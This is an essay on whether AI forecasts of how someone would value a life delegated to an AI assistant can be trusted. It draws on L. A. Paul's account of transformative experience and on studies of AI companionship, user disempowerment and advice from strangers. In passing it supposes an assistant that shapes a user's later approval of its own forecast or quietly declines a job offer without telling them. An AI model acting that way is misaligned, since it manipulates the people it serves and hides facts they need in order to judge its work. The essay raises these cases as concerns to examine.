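# AI forecasts of how you would come to value a life delegated to AI, and how far to trust them

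## The choice to delegate, and why one would ask an AI for a forecast

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as finding the information for an email, writing it and sending it. As agents become able to do more, people can leave more of their affairs to them. The extreme case is a delegated life, in which an AI system makes many of a person's important decisions over years, and the person has limited ways to return to making them. Someone considering such a life cannot know beforehand what it is like or how it will change what they want, but they can ask for a preference forecast, which is an AI system's prediction of how a particular person will later value an option they have not yet tried.

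Suppose an assistant offers to run a person's money, work and calendar for some years, along with many personal decisions, such as where to live and which invitations to accept. The person could leave later, but it would be hard, because by then their accounts, contracts and correspondence would all run through the assistant and they would be out of practice at handling them. The offer comes with a forecast that the person will rate their life 8 out of 10 after three years of delegating, or 7 if they decline.

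The case is invented, though products are moving towards it. In September 2026 Meta released a personal agent called Muse to adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Muse handles schedules and shopping but can also draw up a yearlong exercise plan or set up a business, and that by Meta's account it can negotiate for its user. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised everyone an agent that would work around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances. In November 2026 there was a public quarrel over whether humanity as a whole should delegate to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent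 systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known account of why choices like this one are hard. It starts from the ordinary theory of rational choice, which Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, applies to the decision to have a child. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each act, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the products and picks the act with the highest total:

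EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over its possible outcomes, P is probability and V is value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a team with a 50% chance of winning. You gain $105 if the team wins and lose your $100 if it doesn't. The expected value of betting is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50, and that of not betting is zero, so someone who maximises expected value bets. A more cautious person might follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and keep the money. Both people need to know what winning and losing are worth.

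It is easy to supply V when the outcomes are sums of money. Paul claims that for some experiences nobody can supply V until they have had the experience, and she borrows a thought experiment from Frank Jackson to show it. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything that science can teach about colour, yet when she first sees something red she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson was arguing about whether the physical facts are all the facts, but Paul uses the case to examine Mary's position before she leaves the room. Mary does not know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she has no value to enter for "leave the room". Any number she writes down is a guess, and assigning it would not be rational even if it turned out to be right. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person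 what something is like and they could not have learned this without having it.

Small cases have the same structure. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul (2014) imagines a breakfast menu in Thailand that offers ripe pineapple, which you know, or ripe durian, which you have never tasted. You cannot choose by asking which taste you prefer, but the stakes are low enough that you can toss a coin.

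Paul argues that decision rules made for ignorance do not help here, because they cope with missing probabilities and what is missing is the values. Someone who cannot say which outcome is worst cannot use maximin. Splitting the durian outcome into "delicious" and "disgusting" does not help either, since the chooser still does not know how delicious or how disgusting it would be. Paul concedes that one could list every value the experience might have and spread probability across them, but the calculation would then be too uncertain to give much guidance. Similarly, a perfectly reliable schedule of everything the assistant would do in three years would give the person considering its offer the probabilities but not the values.

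Some experiences also change the standards by which you judge them. Paul calls these experiences personally transformative because they change what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Her standard example is parenthood, which for most people is transformative in both ways. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a survey of the debate, describes the difficulty this adds. You must decide whether to go by your present preferences or by the ones you will have afterwards, which you probably do not know. A transformative choice, then, changes what you care about, and you cannot know beforehand what it will be like to live with the outcome.

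Paul's most famous illustration has both features and adds testimony from people who have already made the choice. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. It brings strength, speed, immortality and new senses, but vampires must avoid sunlight and drink blood, which modern vampires get from cows and chickens. All your friends, whose interests and lives were much like yours, have already accepted. They love it, would not go back if they could, and urge you to join them. When you ask what it is like, they tell you that a human could not understand.

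The friends who have become vampires are numerous, sincere and unanimous, and they know you. But Paul is troubled by the standpoint from which they judge. They are no longer human, "so their preferences are the ones vampires have". Their enthusiasm is good evidence that people who become vampires approve of having done so, but no amount of it can settle whether a human has a reason to become one. Paul grants that other people's reports carry real information, and objects only to resting the whole decision on them.

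In the Edge talk, Paul applies the problem to a more ordinary choice. Someone thinks of themselves as child-free, likes their life and doesn't want children. The real evidence is mixed, but suppose all the research and every parent they ask agree that once they have a child, they will rate parenthood far above their present life. If rationality means maximising value over the rest of one's life, they should have the child, and so give up their present self for a future one who loves different things. Paul sees a kind of self-alienation in this. A person who now dislikes the idea of delegating is in the same position, with the assistant's forecast of 8 in place of the research.

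Paul concludes only that nobody can rationally choose to have a child or become a vampire on the basis of what they expect it to be like. They may still choose rationally on other grounds. She suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become, but by Villiger's account this idea has won little support. One reason is that if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every known consideration, as Paul maintains, it can also outweigh the value of discovery.

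Her critics mostly dispute the premises. Some hold that standard decision theory works from current preferences alone and never required anyone to find a value by introspection, so a transformative choice is simply a very uncertain one. Others deny that what an outcome feels like matters so much. Someone who is losing their home because of unpaid bills and missed appointments has reason enough to accept the assistant's offer, whatever a delegated life feels like. Still others argue that people can learn from testimony what they cannot imagine. The objection from standard theory seems strong as a point about decision theory, but it does little to help the person considering the offer. Whether the value is missing or just extremely uncertain, they would want evidence about it, and they would want to know how good that evidence was.

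### Does delegation fit the pattern?

There is a fair case that delegation is transformative. Few adults have gone for years without making most of their own important decisions, and it is hard to say in advance whether that would feel like relief, idleness, or something unfamiliar. Such a life could plausibly also change the person living it. People come to care about the things they practise and attend to, so a person who no longer weighs job offers or plans their own week may eventually stop wanting to. It also matters that the choice would be hard to undo. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on "big decisions" Paul builds on, held that such decisions change the person who makes them, cannot readily be reversed, and leave the rejected option as a shadow over the life chosen. All of this is conjecture about a life that hardly anyone has led, which should lower one's confidence that delegation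 is transformative.

However, delegating to an AI resembles arrangements people already know. Soldiers, members of religious orders and people with a trusted secretary or a managing spouse have all let someone else decide a good deal for them. Critics of Paul have made a similar point about parenthood. According to the Stanford entry *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argued that looking after a much younger sibling gives someone some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind argued that someone with a good imagination can build up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Paul replied to Harman that someone with close enough experience may already have gone through the transformation, in which case parenthood would not be transformative for them. If that is right, whether an experience is transformative varies from person to person, and delegating to the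 same assistant could be transformative for a self-employed carpenter but fairly familiar to a retired colonel.

The pattern does not hold at all for someone who delegates only small tasks. After Paul's talk, the psychologist Laurie Santos objected that every choice affects later preferences a little, so even taking a cookie is a miniature transformative experience. Paul answered that she had eaten chocolate chip cookies before. She might not know how good this particular one would be, but she knew enough about the kind of thing it was to make a choice. Similarly, people who have an agent wait on hold with an insurer or book a table already know the experience they are avoiding, so they can decide what avoiding it is worth without a forecast.

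Small tasks can add up, though. The Stanford entry illustrates this with love: smiling at a new acquaintance is not transformative, nor is having coffee and later dinner with them, yet decades later the two people have something they could not have imagined at the start. Ullmann-Margalit calls entering a life this way drifting, as opposed to opting, where a person faces the change and takes it up as their own. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies her distinction to AI and cautions that a life entered either way can turn out well or badly. The practical problem with drifting here is that a person who hands over the calendar in March, the bills in June and the job search the next year never reaches the point where they would have asked for a forecast about the whole.

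### From testimony to forecast

When people cannot imagine an outcome, they usually ask someone who has experienced it. Prospective parents ask parents, and prospective emigrants ask those who left earlier. Testimony here means what people who have lived through a change tell us about it, taken as a reason to believe it. Witnesses can tell us how they judged the experience, even though no description can convey what it was like.

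Almost nobody can tell you what a delegated life is like. In *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent*, written for the *New York Times*, Tan (2026) describes two weeks in which Muse had access to Tan's bank accounts and email, ordered groceries, scheduled meetings and phoned a dental insurer. Tan found it the most useful AI app they had ever used. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) was impressed by what a rival agent, Instinct, could do but uneasy about privacy. Both reports are honest and useful, but they are about errands. Paul argues that minding other people's children does not teach you what having your own is like, and two weeks with an agent may not teach you what three years of delegated life would be like. Nobody has spent that long with Muse, which is three months old.

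A forecast seems to fill this gap because it is available before anyone can report on living such a life, and because it concerns one particular person, which even plentiful testimony does not. The philosopher Sarah Moss has shown why that matters with an example about childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance is 50%, since she may belong to the group for whom that figure is wrong. With transformative experiences, it is seldom obvious which traits divide the groups. Paul made a related complaint in 2015 about prospective parents who were sure they would be among the happy ones, because the research needed for an "individually tailored" decision was in its infancy. An assistant with years of someone's messages, purchases and diary entries might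 seem to supply what was missing, though Paul doubted in a footnote that more evidence would ever be enough, because knowing which group you will end up in takes a kind of self-knowledge that the experience itself has to provide. She left open whether a forecaster could predict what the person cannot yet know about herself, which is partly an empirical question.

The forecast also supplies two numbers, 8 and 7, that can stand in for the V missing from the formula. After Paul's talk, the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggested to her the idea behind using such numbers. Everyone already knows what it is for a thing to be good or bad for them, so if a decision depends only on that, a person doesn't need to know what parenthood is like. Someone else can tell them how much good there is in it. Paul agreed that the notion of value needed refining but would not reduce it to pleasure and pain, since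 an experience may be worth having for what it reveals. According to Villiger, she holds that even a person who miraculously knew the correct value would not choose authentically by relying on it, because they would not have reached it by imagining the life for themselves. So people who accept Paul's whole position cannot use the forecast to choose in the way they wanted to, but they can still treat it as evidence, as can people who reject her position.

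Ji warns that a numerical score can make a future appear more settled than it is, so that a question about what kind of person to become looks like a question about odds. Ji's examples are predictions of outcomes such as university admission or success in a job, which leave open what the life would mean to the person living it. The assistant's forecast is more ambitious because it predicts that person's own verdict, so it escapes part of the objection. But the same score of 8 could come from someone who has grown in ways they would welcome today or from someone who has stopped wanting much.

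Before relying on the gap between 8 and 7, a person has several questions to consider. What will they be rating, by whose standards, and might they end up content whichever way they choose? Can a prediction from a system that has lived neither life replace testimony from people who have lived one of them? How often do forecasts like this come true? How much should the person discount the forecast because the company that sells the assistant benefits if they delegate? Hearing the number 8 may itself draw the later rating towards 8. An assistant that arranges somebody's days for three years also has many opportunities to produce the approval it predicted, whether or not anyone designed it to. What tests would a forecast have to pass to ease these worries, and what could a person reasonably decide based on a forecast that passed them?

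## What exactly the forecast predicts

The assistant predicts that the person will rate their life 8 out of 10 after three years of delegating. Rating one's life highly is only one way to value a change in it. Someone could give their life an 8 and still be bored most afternoons, or want to keep the assistant while wishing they had never taken it on. Until the person knows which outcome the forecast is about, they cannot say what would make the forecast true or whether that outcome matters to them.

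### Five things "you will value it" can mean

To "come to value" a life delegated to AI can mean at least five things, each of which needs its own measurement. The person might enjoy the delegated life, want to continue it, be satisfied with their life overall, not regret the choice, or endorse it on reflection, meaning they still approve after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over.

| Prediction | How one could check it after three years |
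|---|---|
| They will enjoy it | Ask them at random moments, over several weeks, how they feel |
| They will want to continue | See whether they keep the assistant when leaving is cheap and easy |
| They will be satisfied with life | Ask them to rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10 |
| They will not regret the choice | Ask whether they wish they had chosen differently |
| They will endorse it on reflection | Show them what the assistant decided and what they gave up, give them time away from it, then ask whether they approve |

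The wish to continue is the easiest measure for a company to observe, because it knows who renews. But a delegated life is hard to leave, so a renewal may show only that the customer could not face rebuilding their affairs. A rating of life as a whole also reflects everything else that happens over three years. A new grandchild or a cured illness could raise the rating to 8 whatever the assistant did.

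Endorsement on reflection is the most demanding target and the vaguest. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how long the person should think. A month without the assistant would teach them something about the life they gave up, but much of what they felt might just come from struggling with unfamiliar paperwork.

The five often go together, and nobody needs to separate them for a small purchase. For a large choice, they can differ widely. Suppose a father delegates his affairs so that he can nurse a sick child. He may dislike the arrangement, want to end it the day the child recovers, and still endorse having chosen it. Another person may feel calm and cheerful all day and yet rate their life a 5 because they think they have done little with it. A forecaster could be right about how either of them feels from day to day and wrong about how they judge the choice.

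### Wanting more of what one likes less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but in gambling and drug use people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also happens when people talk regularly to an AI system that behaves like a friend.

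The researchers used a steering vector to make five versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's freely downloadable language model. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that strengthens a trait when added to the model's internal activity and weakens it when subtracted. The trait was relationship-seeking, which meant joking, claiming to have feelings and past experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in them. The versions ranged from very warm to cold and formal.

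In the main trial, a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a version, a subject (personal matters or British politics), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and came back a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so differences between the daily users and the single-conversation group are only suggestive. Differences between versions within each trial are better evidence of cause.

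After each conversation, the daily users rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the colder ones more so.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. On average the relationship-seeking versions raised this sadness by about 6 points, and the gap widened over the month. Participants also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher on that intention than users of the colder ones, after adjustment for their starting scores. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month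 later.

The averages combine users who changed in different ways. Liking and wanting both increased for 45% of participants and both declined for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person fell into this last group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. An assistant that correctly forecast that people in this group would want to continue would have been wrong to forecast that they would also like it more.

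This extra wanting came with no measured gain in health. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The estimated effect of the relationship-seeking versions on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which makes even a modest average benefit unlikely. For social health, the estimate was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People who had discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics.

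The study is about short chats with a companion, so it applies to a delegated life only by analogy. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful all month. This suggests that people's opinion of an assistant may be steadier if they value it mainly for paying the bills correctly than if they value it for its charm. The evidence that participants wanted the model is also weaker than it looks, since it rests mostly on what they said. When Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, 44% did, but users of the warm versions were no more likely to do so, on average, than users of the cold ones.

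Still, the decline in engagement suggests that early experience can be poor evidence for a forecast. Someone extrapolating from the first session would have expected the 11-point advantage to last. A trial week with the assistant, or a forecast based on other customers' first weeks, could mislead the person in the same way.

### Approval and regret

A rating can also be favourable because the person has not yet seen the consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in real use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They call an exchange disempowering if it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. For example, an assistant may tell someone that their partner is "toxic",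 or write a break-up message for them to send word for word.

An automated classifier sorted 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of them. The severe level for actions is the closest match to a delegated life, because it covers users who hand over many decisions across different parts of their lives. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 6,000 reached that level. Milder forms were much more common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

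To learn what users thought of such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these interactions a thumbs up. The share was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower, whether in beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern reversed when the transcript contained signs that the user had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Users gave those conversations a thumbs up substantially less often than average. Some of these users had sent a relative or a romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

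The low ratings in this reversal partly reflect how the researchers sorted the conversations, because their classifier counted expressions of regret as one of the signs of harm. The comparison confirms that people who voice regret also give poor ratings, but we can't use it to estimate how many satisfied users come to regret what they did. The researchers examined each conversation on its own, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision a month later and never mentioned it to Claude. They found signs of regretted or misaligned action in only 0.018% of conversations in the week's sample, which they think is probably an underestimate. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, who may have had unusually good or bad experiences. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a less directive answer.

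The study also found an exception among users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They kept rating their conversations above the average, and most showed continued belief and no regret. They could hardly regret a mistake they didn't know they had made. A person who delegates their life to AI could be in the same position if the assistant turned down a job on their behalf and never mentioned the offer. A forecast that they would not regret delegating could then come true because they didn't know what they had lost. Endorsement on reflection is a higher standard because the person has to hear about the job before judging.

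High ratings for directive answers could also mean that many people like being told what to do and would continue to. Sharma and colleagues leave that possibility open. They do not count deference as harmful in itself, and point out that a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but no power that matters. By the same reasoning, someone who can no longer fill in a tax return may not want that ability back.

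Another experiment in the study bears on what a forecaster can learn from ratings. Developers train assistants partly with preference models, which predict which of several replies people will prefer. A preference model is in effect a forecaster with a horizon of a few seconds. With the help of an AI model, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had a standard preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking by its scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet its scores gave little indication of whether a reply left the decision with the user. Forecasting a person's verdict after three years would take a different kind of data, which hardly exists yet.

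### Being content either way

Suppose the assistant attempts the most demanding target and correctly predicts that, after three years of delegating, the person will endorse the choice on reflection. They may still have no reason to delegate, because if they had declined, they might have endorsed that choice just as readily.

L. A. Paul has examined this problem with Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for his work on nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. Defenders of nudges often say that a good one makes people better off "as judged by themselves", a standard that appeals to liberals because it leaves the verdict to the people affected. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that this standard is indeterminate for transformative experiences. People might be happy with their choice whichever way they went, in which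 case no single option is best by their own judgement.

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) had already noticed this difficulty in less dramatic settings. The "as judged by themselves" standard is easier to apply when people know what they want and need only help in getting it, as when a clear sign leads a traveller to the right gate, or when they have a problem of self-control and welcome help in overcoming it. It is harder to apply when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

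One of his examples, quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018), concerns a woman whose default health plan is the cheap one with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If she would have liked the expensive plan equally well had it been the default, her contentment doesn't support either default over the other, even though it looks like a success for the cheap one.

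The assistant's two numbers, 8 for delegating and 7 for declining, cover both lives but give only two of the four ratings the person needs. After three years of delegating, the person could rate both the delegated life and the life they would have run themselves. If they declined, they could also rate both. The two ratings missing from the forecast are invented in this table.

| Who is judging | Rating of the delegated life | Rating of the self-run life |
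|---|---|---|
| The person after three years of delegating | 8 | 5 |
| The person after three years of declining | 4 | 7 |

Whichever way they choose, they will prefer the life they have by 3 points. Although 8 is higher than 7, this doesn't show which life is better, because the ratings come from two versions of the person with different standards. The one who delegated may have stopped caring about things that still matter to the one who declined, or may simply give high ratings more readily.

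If the 4 were a 9, the person who declined would look back and wish they had delegated. Both versions would then favour delegating, and the forecast would support it much better, even though the 8 and the 7 had not changed. So the person should ask for all four ratings, or at least for a forecast of whether they would regret declining and whether they would regret delegating. The assistant should predict the same target at the same date in every case. "You will enjoy delegating" and "you would be less satisfied with your life if you declined" cannot be compared, because enjoyment and life satisfaction are different.

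A comparison is also harder to verify than a single prediction. A person who delegates can find out in three years whether they rate their life at 8, but not whether they would have rated it at 7 without delegating. Researchers can estimate such differences for groups by randomly assigning people to conditions, as Kirk and colleagues did with their warm and cold models. Whether a predicted gap of one point is larger than the typical error depends on how accurate forecasts of life satisfaction are.

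Even if the person would be content either way, they can't simply toss a coin, as they could with the durian, because contentment in both lives does not make the lives equally good. Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare may settle some cases that people's own verdicts leave open. If the self-run life would probably bring worse health and fewer friends, that is a reason to delegate even though the person would be content with it. They acknowledge the serious difficulty that some goods may have no common measure. It is not obvious how many hours free of administration would make up for no longer steering one's own career, and a score out of 10 obscures this question because it combines both goods in one number.

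The comparison also helps with Paul's vampires. In her story, the chooser can consult only people who have accepted the bite. The chooser doesn't hear from those who refused, who might be just as glad of their choice and just as unable to see the appeal of the alternative. A forecast covering both lives would at least give the chooser the missing opinions, if it could predict them correctly.

### What developers ask of their assistants

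An assistant may need a forecast of this kind to decide how much to take over, even when nobody asks for one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. To be helpful in the document's sense, Claude should attend to what users want now, the goals behind their requests, and their right to decide matters within their own lives. It should also consider their "long-term flourishing" without becoming paternalistic.

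These aims can conflict over delegation. Suppose a user asks Claude to take over every decision about their career. Respect for their autonomy favours agreeing, because it is their career. To act on concern for their long-term flourishing, Claude would need to predict how they would fare over the following years if it agreed, and if it helped in a more limited way, even if it never expressed the result as a number. Askell and colleagues describe what Anthropic intends, and they warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short.

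A stricter rule would let an assistant take over only what the user would endorse on reflection. Applying this rule before the handover would require a preference forecast, because the user has not reflected on a life they have not lived. The rule seems to guard against the failures in the studies of companionship and regret, since it disregards both momentary liking and contentment that depends on not knowing the facts. But an assistant that applied the rule by itself would be relying on its own prediction to decide how much power to accept. The assistant would also have to decide whether the user's approval counts if it helped produce that approval.

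In March 2026, OpenAI described a different approach, in which its models would follow a chain of command and not pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. The chain consisted of its published specification and instructions from the company, developers and users. OpenAI gave respect for human autonomy as a reason. An assistant that acts on a user's present instructions, within limits set in advance, has less need to predict what the user will later think of those instructions. The user then has to make that prediction, and a user considering a delegated life is likely to ask the assistant for help.

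## Whether a forecast can do the work of testimony

Suppose a woman who is thinking of emigrating to Norway asks a friend who moved there ten years ago. The friend can say that she is glad she went. She can also convey what the life is like by describing the dark winters and the embarrassment of being witty in one language and dull in another. And she can say, "You'll be fine, trust me," a personal assurance that the woman can hold against her if it proves wrong. A source can offer one of these without the others. A survey of emigrants would show how such moves usually turn out, and a good novel would describe the life, but neither would give the woman an assurance she could hold against anyone.

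A forecast has its best chance of replacing a witness on the question of how the choice will turn out, which is what the assistant's two numbers predict. They don't describe what the life is like. The assistant could add a description, perhaps of an ordinary Tuesday in the third year, but philosophers disagree about how much even a human being's description can convey. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, points to people's "wonderful capacities for story-telling" and so doubts that growing up deaf is beyond a hearing person's understanding. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, is more sceptical. She suggests that seeing a graphic film about the Vietnam War wouldn't entitle you to tell a veteran that you know what it is like to have fought in it.

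If Paul is right, the friend in Norway cannot convey what her life is like either, so the forecast is not much worse than her testimony. On Harman's view, she has an advantage because she is telling her own story, whereas the assistant would have to assemble its description of a Tuesday from other people's stories about other lives.

### Knowing how good without knowing what it is like

Several philosophers think that you can rationally choose a life without any grasp of what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that we can estimate the value of an experience we cannot imagine. The Stanford entry gives their example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but cannot describe it. You can rationally decide to look even though you have no idea what you will find.

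Harman imagines similar boxes. People who open one report an amazing new experience, do not seem deluded, and appear to lead more fulfilling lives, while people who open the other report something horrible and seem less happy long afterward. Anyone who has met both groups knows which box to open. Harman then imagines Cecile, who cannot picture herself as a parent. A trusted adviser tells her that the vast majority of people with her personality type, in her situation, have richer lives as a result of becoming parents. Harman thinks that if the adviser is right and Cecile has good reason to trust the adviser, she can know that this is true and rationally have a child because of it.

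Harman does not require the adviser to be a parent, and what the adviser tells Cecile is close to a preference forecast. This is the best argument for letting a forecast replace a witness. If Cecile only needs what she hears to reliably match how lives like hers turn out, it should not matter whether she hears it from a parent, a statistician or a machine. She does need good reason to trust the source, which Harman's story assumes she has.

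The psychologist Paul Bloom reaches a similar conclusion in *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), a dialogue in which a vampire tries to persuade a hesitant man to join her. She argues that outside evidence matters most in transformative choices, because imagination fails in those cases. She also describes a husband who always orders the steak, never likes it, and ends up eating half of his wife's salmon. He forgets this every time, but his wife remembers. One evening he takes his wife's advice, orders the salmon and loves it, and the vampire asks what the husband has lost.

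A wife who has watched her husband eat two dishes can predict his reactions to them better than he can, because she remembers his past reactions better. An assistant with years of someone's messages and purchases might have a similar advantage, but it has never observed that person living a life delegated to AI.

### A stranger's rating against one's own guess

Bloom's vampire relies on research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argues that people should consult those who have already had an experience instead of imagining it. Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested this advice in two experiments published in *Science* in 2009. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes both.

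In the first, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some based their prediction on the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time magazine listed details such as his age, height, hometown and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman was then given the information she had not yet seen, so that all of them knew the same things when they met the man, and she rated the date afterwards. The predictions based on a stranger's rating were off by half as much as those based on the profile and photograph.

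In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they were led to believe would determine which of three personality types they were given. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being given each one. The other half learned only how one earlier student had felt on being given the worst type. The experimenters then gave everyone the worst type, whose description included the remark that such people's partners usually leave them for someone more suitable. The students who knew only another student's reaction had prediction errors 63% smaller than those of the students who had read the descriptions.

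Few participants trusted the method that had given them more accurate predictions. After the speed dates, 75% of the women thought the profile would have given the more accurate prediction, and 84% would have preferred a profile for predicting a future date. According to the investigators' report to the National Science Foundation, which funded the later work, the results held in a Korean sample. People in that work expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', but found them equally useful.

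This is good evidence that a report can beat imagination, at least for brief events, but it does not show that the same holds for three years of a new life. Neither a speed date nor an insulting label changes what a person cares about, so the witness and the listener judged by much the same standards. They were also similar people, mostly students at the same stage of life. Gilbert and colleagues point out that consulting others works better when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when they differ a lot and imagine well (passages from the paper reproduced in Bownds, *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, 2009). They had no way of knowing which is more common in everyday life. The timing of the report probably matters too. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) recommends asking someone who has just got off a cruise ship. A passenger from years ago would be a poorer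 guide, since people misremember how happy they were.

In Gilbert's experiments, the useful information came from someone who had just been on a date with the same man, or had just received the same label. The experiments are often summed up as showing that other people know more about our happiness than we do, which leaves out this detail and so seems to favour an AI system that has read about millions of people. The women who did worse had to work out their reaction from a photograph and a list of facts, and an assistant that has never had a long-term customer is closer to their position. It may reason from such facts much better than they did, but Gilbert's results give no reason to expect it.

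### Choosing by one's own view of the future

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul agrees that expert advice solves the problem of the missing value. An expert can tell a man who has been blind since birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight. He still won't understand what seeing green is like, and Paul thinks this matters because such choices have drawbacks. The skill he has built up over a lifetime at getting around blind will probably decline, and his relationships with his wife and children may change. Knowing what the new life is like would help him understand why it is worth those drawbacks. Similarly, someone who relied on a forecast of 8 would learn that the trade is a good one by their later standards without learning what they were trading.

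Bloom quotes Paul's example of Sally, who decides against having a child because of the research on parents' happiness. Paul's other complaint is that if Sally turns the decision over to the experts and leaves out her own preferences, she seems to give up "her autonomy for the sake of rationality". Bloom's vampire replies that Sally still chooses, with better information. The research matters only if she cares about happiness, so she can ignore it if she wants a child whether or not it makes her happy.

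The vampire seems right that consulting evidence is not the same as deferring to it. But Paul's complaint has more force when the choice is whether to delegate. Someone who accepts a delegated life only because the assistant predicted they would rate it an 8 has already let the assistant make a major decision for them, before finding out whether they like having decisions made for them.

### Witnesses who have already changed

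Even a chooser who is happy to rely on reports still faces Paul's worry about the standpoint from which the vampires judge. In her story, which Bloom quotes, a vampire bit a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism and yoga. The bite was against her will, but now she too loves being a vampire. Her approval shows how thoroughly the bite changes people, but it is little evidence that the bite was good for the woman she had been.

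In her reply to Bloom, Paul makes the point with a harsher case, in which everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards and experts predict that you would be too. That gives you no reason to have one, and a better forecaster would not help, because the experts' prediction is already correct. The objection therefore applies to forecasts as much as to testimony.

In *Transformative experiences*, a 2015 exchange with Bloom and the statistician Andrew Gelman, Paul says that when a person cannot imagine an outcome but has good testimony or data, as with a food their friends recommend, they should use it even if their own imagination disagrees. She thinks the difficulty begins when the choice would also change them, because they cannot look ahead to see whether their later self is the kind of person they want to be.

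Bloom's vampire thinks this proves too much. People's preferences change all the time, and someone who dislikes jazz might sensibly take a course that he knows will make him love it. Likewise, if the man she is talking to is going on a week-long cruise that serves only spinach, he should be glad to start liking it. The man grants this but says morality is different. He thinks it is wrong to treat people as food, so he has a good reason not to become someone who thinks otherwise.

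A jazz course changes a person's taste without harming their ability to judge, whereas a lobotomy damages that ability. A delegated life could do either. People with fewer errands might think more clearly about how they want to live, or they might lose the habit of thinking about it. A person would want to know which of these outcomes the forecast is based on.

### When "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason

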